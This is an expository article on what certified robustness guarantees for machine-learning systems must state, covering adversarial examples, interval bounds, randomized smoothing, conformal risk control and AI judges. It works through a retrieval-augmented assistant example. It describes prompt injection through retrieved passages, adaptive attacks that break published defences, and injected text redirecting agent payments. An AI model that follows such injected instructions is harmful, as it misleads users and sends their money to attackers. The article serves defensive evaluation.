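# What a certified robustness guarantee must state

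## The parts of a robustness guarantee

A certified robustness guarantee is a proved limit on how badly a machine-learning system can do when someone corrupts its inputs or the data it draws on. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, but researchers have since extended these guarantees to other systems, including language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Every guarantee applies to a particular system, set of corruptions and measure of harm, and often holds only with a certain probability. A reader needs to know these conditions to understand the headline number.

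Robustness guarantees address adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system give a wrong output. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too slight to see could alter a network's prediction for an image almost at will. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with a picture that the network labels "panda" and a copy that looks identical but gets a different label.

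Let x be an input and r the perturbation radius, the largest change the attacker may make under a given measure of distance. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within r of x and the system gets it wrong. The change need not always be small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a malicious program, whose writer only needs a version that still does its damage and evades the detector.

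### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

Attacking a system and counting the successes can miss failures. Random trials are unlikely to find rare ones. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A deliberate attack is far more likely to find failures, but when it finds none, the attack may have been too weak.

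*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example using a small network and an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack changed the pixels step by step in whatever direction raised the network's error. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, the network still classified the worst image the attack had found as an eight. An exhaustive search over the same permitted changes then found an image that the network classified as a two.

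Many published defences have failed in this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven appeared strong because they merely foiled the usual search. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past thirteen more, although their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence.

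The same pattern appears in language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. For one model, the strongest attack from a fixed list succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged over the defences, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

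A proof has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. An attacker can write anything in a retrieved document, so the proof must limit what any text could achieve instead of listing possible attacks. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this by having the model read passages in isolation and then combining the separate responses. In a simplified version, suppose a model reads 10 passages one at a time, each reading yields one vote, and the tally is 7 for one answer and 3 for another. An attacker who controls a single passage can change only one vote, which makes the tally 6 to 4 at worst, so the winning answer stands whatever the passage contains.

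A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every corruption within stated limits, or a procedure that establishes this with a proved error rate. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines a verification procedure as one that must refuse to certify any input near which an adversarial example exists, or must refuse with high probability if the procedure involves chance. The procedure may also refuse safe inputs. Exact procedures never refuse safe inputs, but they are too slow for networks of ordinary size.

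Attacks therefore overestimate robustness and proofs underestimate it. If an attack breaks 30 of 100 test images and a proof covers 55, the number of images that no permitted change can break is between 55 and 70.

### Three routes to a guarantee

Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with the interval of values it could take under attack, then passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, a neuron might compute 2a − 3b + 0.5 from two inputs, a and b, and replace any negative result with zero. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the output is 1.1.

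Now let an attacker move each input by up to r = 0.1, so that a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum is lowest when a is lowest and b, which has a negative weight, is highest: 2(0.5) − 3(0.3) + 0.5 = 0.6. It is highest at 2(0.7) − 3(0.1) + 0.5 = 1.6. Both values are positive, so the final step does not change them. If the system answers "yes" whenever the output exceeds 0.5, these two sums prove that it answers "yes" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

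At r = 0.15 the lower end drops to 0.35 and the proof fails. For a single neuron the failure is real, since a = 0.45 and b = 0.35 produce 0.35. In a deeper network it may be an artefact, because the intervals don't track which neurons move together. Two neurons that both output a always differ by zero, yet at r = 0.1 interval arithmetic puts their difference anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. This slack can make the bounds useless for an arbitrary network, so Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have tight intervals. Researchers still build on the method, for example in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Its guarantees are deterministic because it uses no sampling, so a bound that clears the threshold proves robustness for that input.

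Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an input, add random noise to each, label them with an ordinary classifier and take the most frequent label. When nearly all the noisy copies get the same label, a slightly shifted input must get that label too, because its noisy copies largely overlap with the original's. The winning label's share of the vote determines how far the input can move before the result could change.

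Nobody can compute that share exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from m noise samples. An unlucky draw can produce a false certificate, but they keep the chance of this below a failure probability δ, which is 0.1% by default. The guarantee is therefore statistical, but the randomness comes from noise that the certifier generates, so the certifier can always draw more samples to improve the estimate.

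*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs labelled data, a system with an adjustable threshold, and a loss, which is a number between 0 and 1 that scores how bad an outcome is. The method runs the system on a held-out calibration set and chooses the threshold so that the expected loss on the next example is at or below a target risk α. The next example must be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. This guarantee is also statistical, but the randomness comes from which examples appear in the calibration set and afterwards, and the certifier cannot simply generate more of them.

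Basic conformal risk control involves no attacker. To protect against corruption, a team has to build it into the loss by scoring each calibration example according to the worst outcome that any permitted change could cause. Finding that worst outcome, or a safe upper limit on it, again takes a proof such as the vote count above. Angelopoulos and colleagues include adversarial risks among their extensions of the method.

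### The statement and its slots

Results from all of these methods fit into one sentence, with a slot for everything that can vary:

> For [this system] and [this unit], under [these assumptions], for every corruption in [this budget], [this loss] is at most [this bound], with [this probability] over [these random draws], at [this cost].

The unit is whatever the claim is about, such as one particular image or the average question from some population. The corruption budget is the exact set of changes the attacker may make, including the units of measurement. Some parts are trivial. For interval bound propagation, the probability is 1 and there are no random draws, and for basic conformal risk control, the budget allows no corruption. They are still worth stating. Carlini and colleagues observe that without stated limits on the attacker, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to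 refute or trivially false.

Some recent proposals for language-model software record the parts of a guarantee in a form that a machine can check. In *GenOS* (2026), a paper on AI code generation, a certificate lists its numerical bounds, a joint failure probability and the justification for each safeguard, and an entry may read "unsupported". *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists each guarantee with its assumptions and states whether a proof-checking program has verified the guarantee or the proof has yet to be supplied.

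The order of the slots matters as well, in particular whether "for every" comes before or after "with probability". Take a system that picks 1 of 10 passages at random and answers from it alone, while an attacker may corrupt any one passage. Compare two claims:

Under one kind of guarantee, whichever passage the attacker corrupts, the system's random pick has a 90% chance of giving it a clean passage to read. Under a stronger kind, with 90% probability, the pick gives the system a clean passage no matter which one the attacker corrupts, even if the attacker chooses after seeing the pick.

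The claim that begins with "for every" is true because the attacker commits to a passage and the system's pick misses it nine times in ten. The claim that begins with "with probability" is false. Whichever passage the system picks, some corruption hits it, so the correct probability is 0%. In practice, the difference is whether the attacker acts before or after learning the result of the draw.

Both orders occur in the literature. Cohen and colleagues prove the stronger one, that with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise, the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for all changes smaller than the certified radius. In their tests of randomized defences, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know how the system draws its random numbers but not the numbers themselves, which corresponds to the weaker order.

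### An assistant with a 5% target

The running example is an invented company with an assistant that answers staff questions. For each question, a search component retrieves 10 passages from the company's documents, and a language model answers from them. At most k = 1 of the 10 passages is corrupt, but its text may be anything. Xiang and colleagues mainly test a similar setting, with 1 malicious passage among 10. The assistant withholds an answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, which the developers set using n = 999 labelled questions and a target risk α of 5%. At that threshold, it answers 40% of questions.

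The loss is 1 if the assistant shows a wrong answer and 0 if it shows a right one or none, so the 5% is a share of all questions, including the ones it declines. Suppose also that the developers scored each calibration question by the highest loss that one corrupt passage could cause. If they had scored the questions on clean passages, the 5% would hold only for clean passages.

The completed guarantee, which a brochure might call "certified 95% robust", applies to this assistant and the next staff question. If that question is exchangeable with the 999 calibration questions, the chance that a wrong answer appears on the screen is at most 5%, whatever anyone writes into 1 of the 10 passages. That chance is averaged over the draw of the calibration questions and the new one. To achieve this, the assistant withholds 60% of answers.

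| Slot | The assistant | "Certified 95% robust" |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, from the 10 passages onward | Whatever product the phrase describes |
| Unit | The next question, on average | Empty |
| Assumptions | The new question is exchangeable with the 999 | Empty |
| Corruption budget | Any text in at most 1 of 10 passages | Empty |
| Loss | 1 for a wrong answer shown, otherwise 0 | Empty |
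| Bound | 5% | Perhaps 5% |
| Probability and draws | An average over calibration and new questions, with no separate δ | Perhaps 95%, over unnamed draws |
| Cost | 60% of answers withheld | Empty |

Even the one number in the phrase can mean different things. It could be 1 − α, as it is here, or 1 − δ, the confidence that some other bound holds. It could also be a share of test questions. For Xiang and colleagues, a certifiable robust accuracy of 80% means that the answer stays correct for 80% of the queries in one dataset, however the attacker uses the budget. Or the number could come from testing a list of attacks, with no proof involved. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence stopped 94% of the injected instructions in a fixed test suite. It properly labels this a measurement, separate from the part of the system for which it has a proof, but readers could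 easily confuse the two in a brochure.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worry that the word "guarantee" leads users to expect blanket protection and neglect other safeguards. They also describe a classifier that returns the same label, with the same vote share, for every input. Most of its answers would be wrong, but randomized smoothing would certify it everywhere because no change to the input can alter the label.

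## The loss that is bounded

A proof that a label cannot change does not show that the label is correct, so a guarantee must define its loss by stating which outcome counts as a failure. Usually, the failure is that the output changes, is wrong, or causes harm, or that a set of possible outputs omits the true one.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant how many days of leave new staff get. The current policy gives 25, but the search component retrieves last year's policy, which gave 20, so the assistant answers 20. If no single corrupt passage could change that answer, it is stable but wrong. Whether it is also harmful depends on the definition of harm, which somebody has to write down. The company might tolerate an answer that is off by five days and count as harmful only answers that do something worse, such as sending employees to a fake payroll site.

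Requiring stability can also be too strict. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that act by filling in structured commands such as an email or a payment. Text from a web page may properly shape the body of an email but should never set the recipient. The paper therefore counts a field as violated only when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent. Similarly, the answer to the leave question should change when the company changes its policy.

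A guarantee can apply to a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combines the votes of several AI judges into a probability that one of two responses is better, then applies conformal prediction, the method that conformal risk control extends. The score of a calibration example is 1 minus the probability given to its true label. For example, with 999 calibration examples and a target risk of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score, and the set for a new example holds every label that scores no higher. If the cut-off is 0.7, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 produce a set with one label, while 0.6 and 0.4 produce a set with both. Such sets contain the true label at least 95% of the time on average, but a set with both labels does not help choose between the responses, so Li also reports the size of the sets.

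Each of these losses is easy to keep at zero with a system that nobody would want:

| Outcome limited | The loss is 1 when | Developers must supply | Useless system with zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Some permitted corruption alters the output | A rule for when two outputs count as the same | Gives one answer to everything |
| Error | The system shows a wrong answer | True answers | Never answers |
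| Harm | The system shows an output that meets the definition of harm | The definition, and labels that apply it | Never answers |
| Missing truth | The set leaves out the true answer | True answers | Returns every possible answer |

### Stable answers and correct answers

Cullen and colleagues base much of their case against certificates on the difference between stability and correctness. A certificate for a classifier gives a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Papers usually call that second input the nearest adversarial example, which is accurate only if the classifier labeled the first one correctly. Researchers can check this on a test set, where they know the true labels, and report certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. A company using the classifier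 has no true label for a new image. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may bound the distance back to the right label, or to another wrong one.

Their classifier always returns the same label, with a vote share of 0.75 at every input. If the runner-up has the remaining 0.25 and the noise has standard deviation σ, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)), or about 0.67σ, whatever the true label is. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a vote share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

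A stability certificate still tells its user that if the attacker moved the input by no more than the certified radius, the label is the one the system would have given without the attack, so any error was there already. This holds only if the attacker stays within that radius, and a change too small to notice can still exceed it. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, found that unnoticeable changes can make a classifier give an image a wrong label and certify that label at a larger radius than the correct label had on the original image. The two certificates can both be true because the altered image then lies outside the certified region of the original.

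Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still protection, but they think the word "guarantee" is likely to turn certificates into a mere show of security. They also answer the objection that certificates are for specialists at this stage, saying that people without the technical background will rely on them too. Both answers are judgments about how people are likely to behave, and the paper includes no measurements of that behavior. Cullen and colleagues also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because an attacker who can see them learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere.

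The proofs still hold, but this means "the label will not change" is a safer description of most classifier certificates than "the classifier is secure".

### Wrong answers per question and per answer

Because the assistant's 5% is a share of all questions, it is a joint rate, the rate at which questions are both answered and answered wrongly. An employee looking at an answer on the screen cares more about the conditional rate, which is the share of shown answers that are wrong. Out of 1,000 questions the assistant answers 400, and if 50 of those answers are wrong, the conditional rate is 12.5%. In general:

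> conditional rate = joint rate ÷ share of questions answered

If a guarantee limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions, a system that answers only 10% of questions could be wrong in half of its answers, and one that answers only 5% could be wrong in all of them. Withholding answers makes a system less useful, but readers also need to know the share withheld to convert the error rate over all questions into the error rate among the answers given.

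The developers cannot guarantee a 5% error rate among shown answers by lowering the target to 2%, which is 5% of 40%, because a stricter target raises the confidence threshold and the assistant then answers fewer than 40% of questions. They also cannot use the conditional rate directly in basic conformal risk control, which requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The joint loss meets this requirement because withholding an answer can remove an error but cannot create one. The conditional rate, however, can rise when correct answers are withheld. If 1 of 10 shown answers is wrong, the rate is 10%, and if a stricter threshold removes 5 correct answers but leaves the error, the rate becomes 20%.

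### How often attacks happen

The denominator matters in another way when only some inputs are under attack. Rahman and colleagues certify the share of fields that an attacker has violated and the controller has let through. They divide by all fields, attacked or not, and by their definition an unattacked field cannot be violated. It follows that:

> rate over all traffic = attack prevalence × rate among attacked cases

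In their main tests, the violation rates for all fields that set a recipient or an account and for the attacked ones were close, because attackers had targeted between 85% and 94% of these fields. With GPT-4o and a single 10% budget for whole commands, the controller let through violations in 5.02% of all such fields and 5.45% of the attacked ones. Ordinary traffic may contain far fewer attacks. If an attacker reaches 1 field in 100, a controller that stops nothing still meets a 1% budget.

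A question-answering system can also go wrong without an attacker, so the overall error rate must include clean questions. Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of clean questions and on every attacked one. When 1% of questions are under attack, the overall error rate is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 3%, which is below 5%. When attacks rise to 10% of questions, the same system is wrong 11.8% of the time. A bound calibrated on ordinary traffic therefore depends on the attack rate, which the adversary controls.

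Rahman and colleagues point out that developers can calibrate on attacked cases alone. The resulting bound holds however common attacks are, as long as new attacks are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. The running example instead uses worst-case calibration losses, which are never lower than the actual ones, so the 5% bound holds whether attackers corrupt a passage for 1% of questions or for all of them.

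### Averages and rare large losses

Conformal risk control also requires a loss with a known maximum. When that maximum is 1, the method chooses a threshold at which

> (sum of the n calibration losses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the next question, which is assigned the highest possible loss because its actual loss is not yet known. With n = 999 and α = 5%, the calibration losses can total at most 49. If a single loss could reach 100, the added term would be 100, and even a system with no calibration losses would come out at 10%, which exceeds α. If losses had no maximum, no amount of calibration data would be enough.

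Other methods that learn only from samples have the same problem. If one question in a million causes a loss of a million and the others cause none, the average loss is 1 per question. But a set of 999 calibration questions has a 99.9% chance of including none that cause a loss, and its data would then look the same as data from a harmless system.

A company that wants to bound damage in money can cap the damage per question at, say, €100,000 and divide by the cap. A bound of 0.01 on the average loss then means that the capped damage averages at most €1,000 per question. That could be €1,000 on every question or €100,000 on one question in a hundred. If the average loss is at most α, then at most a fraction α/t of questions can have a loss of t or more, so here up to 2% of questions could still cost €50,000 or more. Any damage above the cap counts as only €100,000.

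The assistant's loss counts every wrong answer as 1, regardless of severity. Among 50 wrong answers, 49 might waste a few minutes each while one sends a payment to a thief. The developers could add a second loss that equals 1 only when the damage exceeds €10,000, with a much lower target, but they would soon need more data. With 999 questions, the method cannot certify any target below 0.1%, because the added 1 alone accounts for that much.

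Rahman and colleagues show that averaging a loss over the fields of a command can hide a serious error. If a payment has 10 fields and only the account number is false, the loss is just 0.1, even though the money goes to the wrong account. On InjecAgent, a set of test attacks on agents, a controller with a 10% budget for whole commands kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked field that set a recipient or account. On another benchmark, they tried giving riskier fields more weight and scoring each command by its riskiest field. At a 1% budget for recipients and accounts, the single-threshold losses they tested either exceeded the budget or reduced task success, to as little as 0.4% on one model. They recommend a separate budget for each kind of field, which makes this a problem of differences between subgroups.

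### Labels from an AI judge

Every loss except stability needs somebody to decide which outputs are wrong or harmful, and developers increasingly use an AI judge for this, a language model that grades another model's outputs. If the company had used one to label its 999 questions, the proof would still hold, but it would limit how often the assistant shows an answer that the judge would mark wrong. If the judge misses half of the wrong answers and never marks a right one wrong, a rate of 5% by its labels means that the assistant actually shows a wrong answer on 10% of questions, which is a quarter of all the answers shown. If the judge catches every wrong answer, the limit also holds for answers that are actually wrong, because the judge's count cannot be lower than the true one. Its false alarms only cause the assistant to withhold good answers.

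Let c be the judge's catch rate, the share of failures it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs it flags. If the true failure rate is R, the judge flags a share cR + f(1 − R) of all outputs. For example, a judge with c = 40% and f = 1% flags 4.9% of the outputs of a system that fails 10% of the time. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that researchers routinely report the flagged share as if it were the true failure rate.

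The usual correction is to solve for R, which gives (flagged share − f) ÷ (c − f). In the example this is 0.039 ÷ 0.39, or 10%. Developers have to estimate c and f from outputs that both humans and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals that reflect the uncertainty in those labels as well as in the test data.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test that either certifies that a model's failure rate is below α or declines to. The failure probability δ is the chance that it certifies a model whose rate is really α or higher. The test uses a small set of outputs with human labels and a large set with the judge's labels only. The judge also grades the small set, which yields the estimates of c and f. These convert the target into the judge's terms:

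> α′ = f + (c − f) × α

The test then lowers α′ by a margin for sampling error, and certifies the model if the share of the large set that the judge flags is below this lowered value.

Their simulations used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels, a target of 25% and a δ of 5%. To see the test at work with those settings, suppose the humans find 20 failures among the 100 outputs, and the judge flags 18 of them along with 4 of the 80 good outputs. Then c = 90%, f = 5% and α′ = 26.25%. The margin is

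> 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/10,000 + α²c(1 − c)/20 + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/80 )

which comes to 4.1 percentage points. The model passes if the judge flags less than 22.1% of the large set, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 20.1%. With the human labels alone, the observed failure rate would have to be below 17.9%, so the judge makes it somewhat easier for a good model to pass. If the developers knew c and f exactly, the limit would be 24.1%. Almost all of the margin comes from estimating those two rates on only 100 outputs, so having the judge grade another 10,000 would hardly help.

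If the judge flagged 14 of the 20 failures and 16 of the 80 good outputs, the model would need a failure rate of about 11% or lower to pass, and the developers would do better to rely on the human labels without the judge.

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with real models. They tested small classifiers on toxic comments and hate speech, and a chat model on safety questions, with 1,000 trials in each setting. The test kept false certifications at about the intended 5%. It certified acceptable models more often than human labels alone when the judge was reliable, but not when the judge was weak. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better than the test. It takes the failure rate in the small human-labelled set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large set and the small one. No method matched the version of the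 test that is given the exact values of c and f.

In one trial, the classifier's true error rate was 41% and the target was 30%, so the test should have declined to certify it. But the human-labelled set had only 25 comments, and the judge happened to flag 9 of the 17 that the classifier had got right. That put the estimated false-alarm rate, f, at 53% and raised α′ to 67%. The judge flagged 45% of the large set, which was below α′, so the test certified the classifier. The 45% figure was a sign that the estimate of f was too high, because a judge with a false-alarm rate of 53% and a higher catch rate should flag at least 53% of any large sample.

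The theorem in *Noisy but Valid* puts the chance of a false certificate at δ plus a term of unstated size that shrinks as the samples grow, although the abstract describes the error control as holding for finite samples. The approximation is weakest with few human labels or rare failures. At a failure rate near 5%, 100 human labels would contain about 5 failures for estimating the catch rate. The method also assumes the human labels are correct, and developers must choose the judge on separate data. It does not account for an attacker. A corrupted passage that misleads the assistant could also mislead a judge that reads it, and error rates measured on clean passages would then no longer apply.

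A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler summarises a judge by J = c − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad outputs equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model but only 0.09 for answers from another, with a 95% interval that included zero. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes about 11 points in the corrected result. Fiedler also found a case in which applying the same error rates to both models made the better one look worse, with apparent confidence. If the company replaces the language model in its assistant, it therefore needs new human labels to check the judge, even if the judge stays the same.

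## Calibration data, exchangeability and distribution shift

A change of language model can invalidate a judge's measured error rates, and a change in the questions or documents can invalidate a conformal guarantee. The proof behind conformal risk control shows where it relies on exchangeability.

### From 999 questions to the next one

Let λ be the assistant's confidence threshold. The assistant withholds more answers as λ increases. The developers fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance, ending with one that withholds every answer. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the worst-case loss on question i at threshold λ, which never increases as λ increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the lowest λ on the list for which (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where n is the number of calibration questions. For the assistant, this allows up to 49 losses on those questions.

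The argument for why this works starts with a hypothetical developer who already knows the loss on the new question, the thousandth, at every threshold. She picks the lowest threshold at which at most 50 of the 1,000 questions incur a loss. Her choice depends on which questions are in the set but not on their order. If the questions are exchangeable, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the new question incurs a loss at her threshold with probability at most 50/1,000, or 5%.

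The real developers count the unknown new loss as 1 and allow only 49 losses among the other 999. Whatever the new loss is, the total at their threshold is at most 50, so their threshold is at least as strict as the imaginary developer's. A stricter threshold cannot raise the loss on any question, so their risk is also at most 5%.

This argument doesn't require the language model to be good or its confidence scores to be accurate. Poor scores only make the assistant withhold more answers. The average loss is also close to the 5% target, between 4.8% and 5%, if the questions are independent draws, confidence scores never tie, and answering every question would push the loss above 5%.

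The 5% is an average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to outlining polyps in medical images, using 1,000 calibration images, a target loss of 10% and 1,000 random splits. The loss on the remaining images averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%. Other procedures limit the risk for most calibration sets instead of on average.

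The last step of the proof fails if a stricter threshold can raise the loss. Suppose the assistant is wrong on a different random tenth of questions at each candidate threshold. With enough thresholds, one will show only 49 losses in 999 by chance, and the rule will select it, although the next question still has a 10% chance of a loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when stricter thresholds can raise the loss, the risk can come arbitrarily close to the maximum loss. They repair the method by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from the safest setting and loosen it only while the average stays within the target. Their proof doesn't require that stricter settings never raise the loss. It instead sets conditions on how smoothly the losses vary and how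 little the chosen setting depends on any single example.

The added 1, which rules out targets below 0.1% with 999 questions, sets a limit for every n:

> α ≥ 1 ÷ (n + 1), or equivalently n ≥ 1/α − 1

| Target risk | Fewest calibration questions | Losses allowed among 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 99 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | None certifiable |

Below the limit, the developers can only withhold everything. At the limit, one confident mistake in the calibration set, or one wrong label, forces the threshold above that question's score. Rahman and colleagues ran into this limit with the fields of agents' commands. For each model, they had between 145 and 531 calibration fields that set a recipient or an account, enough for a 1% target. No calibration set had more than 22 fields holding credentials such as passwords, so the smallest certifiable target for those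 fields averaged 6.7% for the model with the most data and 63.6% for the one with the least. They therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, and the resulting certificate covers only the pool as a whole.

### What counts as one example

The number n is meaningful only if the examples are separate draws. One run of an agent on one task, called an agent episode, can produce several fields of the same kind, and Rahman and colleagues warn that counting each field as a separate example can overstate n.

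Suppose a team records 100 episodes in which an agent sends an email to 10 recipients, for 1,000 recipient fields in total. In 1% of episodes, an attacker's text replaces all 10 recipients, and in the rest it replaces none. The chance that all 100 recorded episodes are clean is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the team sees no violations in 1,000 fields and certifies a 0.1% target, although the true rate is 1%. Even if the threshold blocks every such attack whenever the calibration set contains one, the average risk is 0.37 × 1%, nearly four times the target. If the 1,000 fields were independent, the chance of a clean set would be only about 0.004%.

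The 1,000 old fields come from episodes of 10 fields each, and the new field comes from a separate episode, so swapping it with an old one would change the joint distribution. Rahman and colleagues describe two remedies. The team can keep one randomly chosen field per episode, or it can score each episode as a whole, assigning a loss of 1 if the controller lets through any violated field of that kind. Both remedies reduce n to 100, so the smallest certifiable target is about 1%. Scoring whole episodes also changes the claim to a limit on the share of episodes with at least one violation.

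In their own data, each episode had at most one attacked field of each kind, so violations could not occur in clusters, but extra harmless fields could still inflate n. Their main results count every field and depend on the stated assumption that fields of the same kind are independent. The staff assistant has a similar problem if one employee rephrases a question five times, or if fifty employees ask about the same announcement on the same morning.

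### What to declare about the calibration set

Readers need a description of the data to judge whether exchangeability is plausible. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the necessary detail. Its system marks sentences in AI-written medical summaries that the source text does not support, and uses conformal risk control to limit the chance that a document contains an unmarked, unsupported sentence.

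The sampling unit is the document, which avoids counting sentences from one summary as separate evidence. Two documents about the same patient could still be related, so the team searched for likely repeat patients. At most 1.2% of documents were affected, and removing them changed the measured risk by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

GPT-5 supplied the calibration labels, and two clinicians independently checked 46 documents. On whether a summary of a hospital record had omitted something important, GPT-5's agreement with the clinicians was 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.85. For records of doctor-patient conversations, the figures were 0.66 and 0.72. Bedi and colleagues therefore state their guarantees relative to the calibration labels, and note that a hospital could calibrate on clinicians' labels instead.

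They also fixed the models, grading instructions and candidate thresholds before calibration. This matters because tuning fits a system to the examples used. If the company's developers had rewritten the assistant's prompt until it did well on the 999 questions, those questions would be easier for the assistant than the next question, and no longer exchangeable with it.

A guarantee should also state the dates and source of its calibration data. Bedi and colleagues advise each new site to recalibrate on its own documents. They split each dataset at random, which makes calibration and test documents exchangeable by construction. This checks the procedure, but not whether a threshold set on last year's notes suits this year's.

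For the staff assistant, the declaration would state the dates of the 999 questions, how the company selected them, who labelled them, which version of its documents they were labelled against, and what data the developers used for tuning. A sample drawn only from complaints would not represent ordinary questions. The company should also state who could alter the calibration set, because an attacker who can do so can move the threshold.

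### How far a shift can move the bound

Once the population changes, the 5% no longer follows from the proof. One way to quantify the change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to any one event. Take the event "the assistant shows a wrong answer at the chosen threshold". If it has probability 5% in the calibration population and the distance is 0.1, its probability in use can be at most 15%. Rahman and colleagues state the general form for a threshold that stays fixed:

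> risk in use ≤ α + total variation distance

The error rate can reach this limit. Suppose questions about a new payroll system replace a tenth of all questions, the assistant had previously answered correctly or declined all the questions they replace, and it confidently gets every new one wrong. The original errors remain, so the error rate rises from 5% to 15%.

The distance is hard to know in practice because it covers everything that can affect the loss, including the text of the questions and passages and the right answers. To measure only the part that matters, the change in the error rate, developers need labelled questions from the new population, and they could use those to recalibrate. Rahman and colleagues therefore call the bound useful only when the distance is known or tightly limited, and recommend collecting fresh labels.

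The bound is also a worst case. When Rahman and colleagues gradually added noise to the detector, a fixed threshold for each kind of field exceeded its 2% budget only once the distance reached about 0.41, where the formula allows 43%. Their conformal thresholds for each kind of field, left unchanged, also stayed within 2% on eight new combinations of models and attacks. From the start, those thresholds had produced far fewer violations than the budget allowed.

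In another of their tests, the attackers stopped copying text word for word, which was the main signal the detector relied on. A single threshold calibrated under the old conditions then let through an average of 4.8% violations, and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attack brought the average down to 0.04%, but the controller had to block or alter 84% of harmless fields.

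### Reweighting the calibration set

Some shifts change how often each kind of question appears but leave the right answers alone. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Developers can correct for it by giving each calibration question x a weight w(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in the calibration population. The rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues becomes

> (w(x₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)) ÷ (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)) ≤ α

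where x without a number is the new question. The threshold can now differ from one new question to the next.

Suppose payroll questions make up 20% of the calibration population and 50% of questions in use. Each payroll question then gets a weight of 50/20 = 2.5, and each other question gets 50/80 = 0.625. Suppose also that 200 of the 999 calibration questions are about payroll, and that these account for 20 of the 49 losses. For a new payroll question, the left side is (20 × 2.5 + 29 × 0.625 + 2.5) ÷ 1,001.9, or about 7%. The old threshold fails, so the assistant has to withhold more answers.

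Reweighting cannot create data about questions that the calibration set barely covers. If payroll had made up 1% of the calibration population, each payroll question would have a weight of 50, and the term for the new question alone would use about 4.8 percentage points of the 5% target. A topic absent from the calibration population has no finite weight. Reweighting also doesn't help when the company changes its leave policy, because the same question then has a different right answer.

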